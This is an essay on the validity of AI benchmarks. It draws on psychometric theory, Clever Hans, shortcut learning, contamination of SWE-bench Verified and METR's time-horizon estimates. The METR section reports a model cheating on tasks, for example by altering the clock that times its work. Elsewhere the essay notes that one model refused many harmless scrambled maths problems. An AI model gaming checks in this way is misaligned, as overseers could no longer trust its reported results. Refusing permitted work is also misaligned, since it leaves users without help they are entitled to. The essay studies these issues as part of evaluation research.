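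Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and it is much easier to get than validity. Measuring a person's head with a tape gives almost the same number every time, but the number is no guide to how well the person reasons. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. If a model takes the same benchmark twice and scores 81 and 82 per cent, the scores are good evidence that the benchmark is reliable but almost no evidence that it is valid.

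### When tests agree because they share a format

Every test measures an ability by some method, such as multiple-choice questions or ratings by friends. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that people's scores depend on the method as well as the ability, so two tests can agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different abilities.

Suppose that a score $T$ on a multiple-choice reasoning test is made up like this:

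$$T = 0.5A + 0.6F + E$$

$A$ is the test-taker's reasoning ability, $F$ is their familiarity with the format, and $E$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The weights 0.5 and 0.6 are called loadings. $A$, $F$ and $E$ are independent, and $A$, $F$ and $T$ each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Squaring the loadings therefore shows that ability accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in scores and familiarity with the format for 36 per cent. $E$ accounts for the remaining 39 per cent.

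A second reasoning test has the same format and loadings as the first. Multiplying the two tests' loadings on each factor they share and adding the results gives their correlation. The table shows this correlation for four possible second tests, assuming that familiarity with one format is unrelated to familiarity with another, and that the other ability, say mental arithmetic, is unrelated to reasoning.

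| Second test | Calculation | Correlation with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same format | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Same ability, different format | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Different ability, different format | nothing shared | 0 |

More than half of the 0.61 correlation between the two multiple-choice reasoning tests (0.36) comes from their shared format, though a publisher who had only those two tests would probably report the 0.61 as proof that they confirm each other. Campbell and Fiske thought it common sense that a test should correlate more strongly with a different method of measuring the same ability than with a test of something else that uses the same method. These tests fail that requirement because the first correlation is 0.25 and the second is 0.36, which means they measure format more than reasoning.

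Adding more tests of the same kind helps only a little. If the publisher averages four multiple-choice reasoning tests, ability accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in the average, up from 25 per cent for one test. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of the format, which all four tests share. If the four tests use different formats, ability accounts for about 57 per cent.

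Real tests did no better when Campbell and Fiske checked published data. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The simpler explanation for the high correlation is that children give good ratings to classmates they like, though polite children may really be more honest. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, running in an activity wheel was used to measure both hunger and thirst. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as either did with itself on a retest, so they barely distinguished hunger from thirst.

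Nobody knows the loadings of a real test in advance, but a tester can sometimes put limits on them. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with success at an ingenious laboratory puzzle, perhaps at least 36 per cent of that variation reflects creativity. That leaves a wide range for creativity's share, from 36 to 84 per cent, and the lower limit is uncertain because the test and the puzzle could share something irrelevant, such as their format.

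### Whether validity belongs to the test or to the interpretation

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself, and that it depends on how well evidence and theory support that interpretation. A low score on a chemistry exam written in English may support the conclusion that a candidate knows little chemistry if she reads English fluently, but not if she can barely read the questions.

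Messick described two main ways for an interpretation of test scores to go wrong. The test may cover too little of the construct, as a driving test without a motorway does. Or something outside the construct may affect the scores. This can make the test harder for some people, as English does for the Hungarian chemist, or easier, as when a candidate has already read the passage in a comprehension test. Shortcuts and contamination make AI benchmarks easier in this way. People can disagree about what lies outside the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power".

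Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that the concept had become too complicated. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and differences in temperature move the mercury, whatever anyone believes about it. This definition rules out many measures that only correlate with the attribute. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow. So Borsboom and colleagues wanted researchers to study how an ability affects test scores, rather than how it relates to other abilities.

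The two views often agree, but they disagree about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) uses this example to argue against the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who held, much as Messick did, that an interpretation is valid to the extent that evidence supports it. Eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence for their phlogiston measurements, so on Kane's view those measurements seem to have been valid at the time. On Borsboom's definition they were never valid, because phlogiston does not exist. *The end of construct validity* adds that if validity is only the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then "this test measures nothing" could be a highly valid interpretation of a test's scores.

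Messick's defenders can reply that people can have good evidence for a false belief, as those who watched Vaucanson's duck eat did. If "valid" means "well supported", an interpretation can reasonably be valid one year and invalid the next. This is a fair defence of how Messick used the word. But most people who hear that somebody has validated a benchmark will assume it measures what its name says, which is closer to Borsboom's meaning.

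The two views also disagree about the multiple-choice reasoning tests, but in the opposite direction. Taken literally, Borsboom and colleagues' definition makes each test valid for reasoning, since reasoning exists and differences in it cause a quarter of the variation in scores. By the same definition, each is also valid for familiarity with multiple choice. On Messick's view, "she scored higher, so she reasons better" is a poorly supported interpretation, because if scores follow the usual bell curve, the higher scorer of two people is the better reasoner only two times in three. Borsboom and colleagues can say that whether a test measures something is a separate question from how well it does so, but anyone choosing between two candidates, or two language models, needs to know both.

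### Benchmarks of general ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) complains, as Freiesleben does, that AI researchers infer an ability directly from a benchmark score. He says several papers, including one by Raji and colleagues (2021), ask benchmark makers to justify this inference.

The step is hardest to justify when the ability is supposed to be general. Content validity requires something to sample from. Someone writing a test of English spelling can draw words at random from a dictionary, and the score will estimate how many of the dictionary's words a person can spell. No comparable list of cognitive tasks exists. A benchmark with 200 tasks may be much broader than one with 5, but if its makers chose the tasks because they were easy to write and mark, the score estimates performance on tasks of that kind. However many tasks the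 makers add, they will probably leave out ones such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan.

A language model's general ability may not meet Borsboom's first condition, because the model may have hundreds of separate skills and no general ability underlying them. In that case no test could be valid for its general ability, although an average over many tests might still be a useful summary, just as a cost-of-living index is useful even though there is no single thing called the cost of living.

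Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how benchmark makers handle such questions. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for papers that mentioned both benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189. Screening by GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522, which 29 expert reviewers checked. The reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and filled in a questionnaire about each.

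| What the benchmark or its paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Scores answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Compares the results with those of a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
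| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Only about a third of the papers made the kind of comparison needed to test convergent validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, which is the same problem as with the two psychologists and aggressiveness.

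The lack of statistics is a failure of reliability that is easy to fix. If one model gets 81 per cent of 200 questions right and another gets 79 per cent, each score could easily be five points too high or too low by luck. If a paper ranks the models without reporting this uncertainty, readers learn almost nothing about which is better.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and on average their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also describes only what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argue that it is. But a reader who has only the paper can't tell such a benchmark from an invalid one.

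Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The most basic is to define the ability precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure the ability's parts separately. If experts can't agree on a definition of reasoning, test makers can at least state what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer.

A test should also measure only the ability it claims to measure. The benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using word problems from primary-school mathematics. It marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. A crude version of that rule would accept "18" and reject "eighteen", penalising a model for how it writes numbers. More than a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require answers in a particular structure, such as a computer format. The reviewers suggest testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and letting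 it try again if it gets only the format wrong. Whether it is fair to penalise formatting errors depends on the construct, as Messick said. If a model will be used to fill in forms, for example, the test should include its ability to follow a format.

Test makers should also choose a representative sample of tasks. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That is sensible in an exam for teenagers, but a model's AIME score won't show how well it handles harder arithmetic. The reviewers also prefer newly written questions to recycled ones, since models may have been trained on the old ones.

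### Separating ability from size

Kearns, who co-wrote that review, also tried to estimate abilities directly from benchmark scores. He hopes that even if each mathematics benchmark is flawed, many of them together will give a good estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. As the example of the four reasoning tests shows, using more benchmarks cancels out the faults that each has separately, but not the faults they share.

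Psychologists often use latent factor models, which explain the correlations between scores on many tests by supposing that a few unobserved abilities affect all of them. Researchers have applied these models to AI, but Kearns argues that the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for a language model's number of parameters. Larger language models do better on almost every test, so scores on different tests rise together.

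The same thing would happen in a school that tested all its pupils, aged five to eleven, in reading, arithmetic and drawing. Scores on all three would rise together because older children do better at each. A careless researcher might conclude that the tests had revealed a general talent. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a test question whose results correlated 0.95 with age in a primary school "would surely be suspect". Children really do read better as they get older, so the effect of age isn't a measurement error, but it is a mistake to interpret that effect as reading ability.

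Computer scientists have approached the problem differently, using scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size. One version condenses a model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers and uses those to predict its performance on new tasks. Kearns objects that this method makes no allowance for measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as signs of ability, which makes its predictions for other benchmarks worse.

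Kearns's own "structured capabilities model" combines the latent factor model with scaling laws. In it, size affects a language model's abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some error in each score. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of benchmark scores. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model, after accounting for complexity, and didn't have that model's single dominant factor, which tracked size. It also made more accurate predictions than the scaling laws about benchmarks unlike those it had learned from.

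These predictions are the sort of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and a better reason to believe in an ability than a single high score. But they don't show what the ability is. If every benchmark in a collection were multiple choice, a factor for skill at multiple choice would also predict scores on the next multiple-choice benchmark. To rule that out, someone would have to test the same abilities in several formats, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

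### How the scoring rule changes what a test measures

The rule for marking a benchmark's answers matters as much to its validity as the questions do, though discussions of validity usually focus on the questions. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026) explains that this is not how long the model keeps running. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

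| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The model, the tasks and the attempts are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Suppose a model is told to make a program run faster and instead alters the clock that times it. If the attempt counts as a failure, the test measures whether the model does what the task's author wanted, but if it counts as a success, the test measures whether the model can get the checking software to accept its work. These are different constructs, though both are real abilities, and a bank's security department might worry more about a model's ability to alter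 the clock than its ability to speed up the program.

Leaving out the attempts with cheating makes the estimate less certain and could bias it. METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do without cheating, removing those attempts removes many of its failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

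METR's standard rule may instead underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The figure of 11.3 hours is therefore a reasonable measure of what the model will do when given these tasks, but a worse measure of what it could do if it tried to follow the rules. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. As Cronbach and Meehl would have advised, it also looked at the rest of the network, using the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI to judge how capable the model was.

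### Is difficulty in measuring AI a sign of intelligence?

Mark Pesce, of the University of Sydney, thinks that such difficulties are good evidence for artificial general intelligence. His short argument, Pesce (2026), in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, ends with a new version of the saying: "If it quacks in practice, it's a duck in principle." It runs:

1. For 150 years, people have been unable to measure human general intelligence properly, because it can't be split into measurable parts, it is too general for any specific test to capture, and people keep changing what they require.
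2. AI evaluation is now failing for the same reasons.
3. The reasons are the same because the thing that people are trying to measure is the same.
4. So artificial general intelligence already exists.

Difficulty in measurement is common throughout psychology, so it is not strong evidence of general intelligence. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of predictions, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. The schoolchildren's courtesy and the hunger of the animals in the wheel were also hard to measure, but nobody would conclude that either is a form of general intelligence.

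Pesce could reply that he is relying on the particular reasons for the difficulty, not on the difficulty itself. This is a better argument, but each of his reasons has a more ordinary explanation. Researchers may fail to split "reasoning" into parts because they haven't agreed on what it means, as Bean and colleagues found with many definitions. People may change their requirements because they discover that the old test could be passed without the ability. And when models reach the top of a benchmark, it shows that the benchmark was too easy for them, but not what produced their scores.

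METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol fits the ordinary explanations well. The estimates were far apart because the model had cheated, and excluding the cheating left too few informative long tasks. Cheating may take some intelligence, but the uncertainty came from how to count the cheating, and it would have been just as great if a much simpler program had found the same loophole.

Pesce's argument still has some merit. A chess program is easy to evaluate because it does one thing and either wins or loses, whereas a system that can attempt almost any task is hard to evaluate because there is so much to test. Difficulty in evaluating a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is general. But the range of tasks that people give these systems already shows their breadth, so failed evaluations add almost no further evidence of it.

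If difficulty in measuring a system's general intelligence is evidence that the system has it, then by Bayes' rule ease of measurement is evidence against it. Suppose somebody devised a test of general intelligence that was quick, fair and impossible to cheat, and language models passed it. On Pesce's reasoning, the ease of the measurement would count against their having general intelligence, even though the result would be the best reason yet to think they had it.

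## Passing a test without the ability

In 1904, many people in Berlin believed that a horse called Hans could do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and he seemed able to count, add, spell, read, recognise musical notes and name the day of the week on which a date fell. Nobody could find a trick, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had looked for the usual methods of animal trainers. Hans also answered people other than his owner, Mr von Osten. Sceptics suggested that he was listening to the questioner's tone of voice or picking up rays from their brain.

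In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the matter. He first varied what the questioner knew. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the question when both men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue could not explain the horse's failures. Later he varied what Hans could see by fitting him with large blinders.

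| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (questioner knows the answer, or doesn't) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (the same) | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Tapping a number in blinders (Hans sees the questioner, or doesn't) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer. Discomfort from the blinders can't explain his score of 6 per cent, because he was also wearing them when he scored 89 per cent.

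An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, which would suggest that he could answer without visual signs.

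The signs were tiny movements of the head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making the movements deliberately, and onlookers who didn't know what to look for never noticed. Hans was remarkably good at reading people, which nobody had meant to test.

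### Taking away the cue

Hans had found a shortcut, a way to get a test's answers right without using the ability the test is meant to measure. A test-taker can also repeat memorised answers. This is a risk with language models whenever there is contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or answers. Contamination can happen by accident, since developers train models on much of the public internet.

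Testers can look for both problems in the way that Pfungst did:

1. They guess what, apart from the ability, could have produced the right answers.
2. They change the test so that this cue no longer leads to the right answer but the ability still does.
3. They see whether the test-taker still succeeds.

The second step is the hardest. If the change also makes the test more difficult, a lower score may reflect the added difficulty. If it leaves another cue in place, continued success proves little. Hans once got 4 of 14 dates right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and had worked out the days. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could answer.

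### BERT and the word "not"

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker chooses which of two further premises makes the reason support the claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT's best run got 77 per cent right, compared with about 80 per cent for people without training in the task and 50 per cent for guessing.

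Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was using a shortcut. In 64 per cent of items, only one of the two premises contained the word "not", and that premise was correct 61 per cent of the time. Other common words gave weaker hints. Niven and Kao then trained and tested BERT on the pairs of premises alone, without any claim or reason, and it still reached 71 per cent accuracy.

To remove the cues, they added a mirror image of each item, with the claim reversed. Slightly reworded, one pair runs:

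| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct premise | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong premise | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

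A system that looks only at the premises will choose the same premise both times and get exactly one of the two items right. Someone who follows the argument should find the mirrored item about as easy as the original. BERT averaged 50 per cent on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the BERT they tested, which had learned the task from only 1,210 examples, all with the cues in place. Their result is weaker evidence of what BERT could have learned from a large set of examples without cues.

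*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that a simple language model did no better than guessing on the final test, and concluded that looking at words and phrases wasn't enough to solve the task. But a better learner found cues that the programs in that paper had missed. If testers use a simple program to estimate how often systems without an ability will pass, their estimate can therefore be far too low for a stronger system.

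### Right definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in which no single word gives the answer away. It starts from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. An examiner can therefore infer from the answers to a few well-chosen questions whether a person understands the concept.

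They make this precise by treating an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts every relevant example into valid and invalid. The correct function is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of functions people actually have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which any function in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. Models may have functions outside $F_h$, so a model can answer every question in $S$ correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

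The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

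The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. After a correct definition, their reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Guessing would get half the classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance. The models got a little over a quarter of the classifications wrong. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complained that the doubling inflates the numbers, but then halved the figures for all three tasks, although only the classification figures had been doubled.

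The critic's better objection is that the study didn't measure a human baseline. Students often memorise definitions for exams, and some can't apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose those examples to illustrate the point. They also simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that passing it made later success only modestly more likely. That is decent evidence that the problem goes beyond relying on a single question, but it doesn't show how often people would fail.

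Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To show that it understood this, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table with numbers that were all different and gave exactly four such outcomes. A person who fully understood the concept could easily make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory writing task whose concept it had defined correctly, but only 18 per cent of those in psychology, which suggests that the difficulty of the task explains a good part of the failure rate.

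Newer models contradicted themselves much less often in one test. The researchers asked a model to write an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering, did so under 2 per cent of the time. But in another test, where models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly and then graded their own answers, o3-mini made more errors than GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, so the rates don't describe current models, but the method could be used on any model.

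### Changing the numbers and the wording

The simplest check for a memorised answer is to change the question slightly. Suppose a well-known problem is to work out how many pencils Tom has left after he buys 6 boxes of 8 and gives away 5. The answer is 43, but it becomes 49 if each box holds 9 pencils. A model that still answers 43 is probably reciting, while one that answers 47 has probably made an arithmetic error. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this test and its counterpart, in which the wording changes but the answer should stay the same.

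In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the number changes. Their program works out the calculation behind a problem, picks new numbers that are still small and sensible, and recalculates the answer. They tested three openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B). On GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems, accuracy fell by between 12 and 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98 per cent.

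Even a model that had memorised nothing would probably score somewhat lower on the new GSM8K problems, because they were made only from problems that a model had already solved. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. It will solve about 900 of them. Given the same 900 again, unchanged, it will solve about 810, so its score on them will fall from 100 per cent to about 90. A fair test of the effect of new numbers would compare scores on the changed problems with scores on a second attempt at the originals. The high scores on the simpler sets also count against recitation as a general explanation, since a recited answer to a renumbered problem would be wrong however simple the problem was. Barker and colleagues have good evidence that these models are unreliable at longer problems, but weaker evidence that memory is the reason.

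*ReverseMath* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model may have memorised an answer and also be able to work it out, in which case its final answer won't show whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. One remedy is to keep a word problem's story but ask for a different quantity, such as how many boxes Tom bought if he has 43 pencils left.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions without changing the mathematics. They used 13 transformations, such as spelling every word backwards, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or alternating its words with those of another problem. The instructions explained how to undo each transformation, so a patient person could recover the original by hand.

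GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models in early 2026, handled the scrambled problems well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them, which counted against it but doesn't show that it couldn't solve them. The five open models did much worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54 per cent, and under some transformations a model solved none of the problems.

Scrambling tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. It is a poor test for memorised answers, because a model that unscrambles a famous problem can then recall the solution. The drops in accuracy may also be partly due to the extra work of unscrambling. When Golikov and colleagues gave the open models several unscrambled problems in a row and marked only the last, accuracy fell there too.

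Even so, leading models are clearly less sensitive to wording than they used to be. Barker and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 Turbo and other models of its time lost more than 25 per cent of their accuracy when testers altered questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up under far stranger alterations. Smaller models remain sensitive to such changes, and a leading model's resistance to scrambled text is weak evidence of whether it has seen the answers.

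### Errors in both directions on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard benchmark for programming. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a bug report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems and remove the unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

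Its audit covered 138 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, though its detailed account describes the faults as being in the tests, the problem descriptions or both:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a perfectly good fix with a different name would fail.
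- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests also checked for repairs to two others.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but it does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A perfect programmer who failed all of those and passed the rest would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so scores had very little room to rise through ability alone.

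The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, over as many as 15 turns per problem. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, each of the three models questioned could reproduce details of the original fix, sometimes word for word. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number. These results show that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

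The two errors do not cancel out, even roughly. When a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, a good programmer who has never seen the problem fails, while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. A pass on that problem is evidence of memory, and a failure is almost no evidence about ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that the setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software.

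OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

### When a shortcut stops being one

Remembering when a setting was introduced isn't obviously cheating, since a programmer who had worked on the same software for years might remember it too. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Knowing the software's history is part of being good at maintaining it, but it doesn't show how the model will handle a program it has never seen. Remembering the exact fix is even less useful, because that bug has already been fixed.

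A number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The digits of 5,274 add up to 18, so it is divisible by 3. A pupil who uses this shortcut avoids the long division but can still recognise multiples of 3. The shortcut works for every whole number because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. But choosing the premise with "not" in it worked because of how people had happened to write the test, and it stopped working when Niven and Kao wrote more items.

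A method that works wherever the ability would is as good as the ability for someone who only needs the answers. Hans's method fell well short of that standard, because it failed whenever nobody present knew the answer, which is when people most need to count. Ned Block would still object to a giant lookup table, but no real system could hold one. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues similarly that language models are reasoning when they imitate the steps people use to think through a problem, because this can produce new information. That is plausible for a model that solves the problem about Tom's pencils with any numbers and in any wording, since it would be odd to insist that such a model only appears to do the sum.

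The word "wherever" causes difficulty because a tester can try only a few hundred variations and has to guess about the rest. The digit trick doesn't have this problem, because anyone who knows about the remainders knows it will work for numbers nobody has tried.

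## Comparing people and machines on the same test

Hans passed arithmetic tests without being able to count, but a test-taker can also fail a test of an ability it has. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught got away" follows the ordinary rules of English, yet most people can't make sense of it when they hear it. With a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse got away. They know the rules but run out of short-term memory while applying them.

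The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is what a speaker or machine is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion under particular conditions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people should respect this distinction when they compare humans with machines.

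Two common mistakes in such comparisons are to conclude that a machine lacks an ability because it failed a test, and to assume that a test that works for people also works for machines.

### Auxiliary demands

Nearly every test requires something besides the ability the tester wants to measure. These extra requirements are called auxiliary demands. An arithmetic exam, for instance, also requires candidates to read the questions and stay calm. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who does badly because she is too nervous. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model that fails a test must lack the ability.

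Models presumably don't get nervous, but the wording of a question or the format of the answer can impair their performance. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject. They can ask it whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, or check whether it gives that sentence a lower probability than the version with "are". The question requires the model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, which many fluent speakers do badly. Research that Millière and Rathkopf discuss concluded that this demand is irrelevant to the knowledge of grammar the researchers were interested in.

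Auxiliary demands can be used to excuse any failure, just as a parent can blame nerves for every bad exam result, but the excuse can be tested. If nerves were the problem, the student should do better on equally hard questions in a relaxed setting. Likewise, if an auxiliary demand caused a model's failure, the model should do better when that demand is removed and the rest of the task is kept as hard as before. Several researchers tried this in the best-known dispute of this kind.

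### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper about reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out their thinking before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
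- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers preferred these puzzles to the usual mathematics benchmarks because they could control the difficulty and worry less about contamination. They tested each model 25 times at each size. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they also wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of room to write more.

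Shojaee and colleagues also put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that reasoning models "still fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

### Did the models run out of room?

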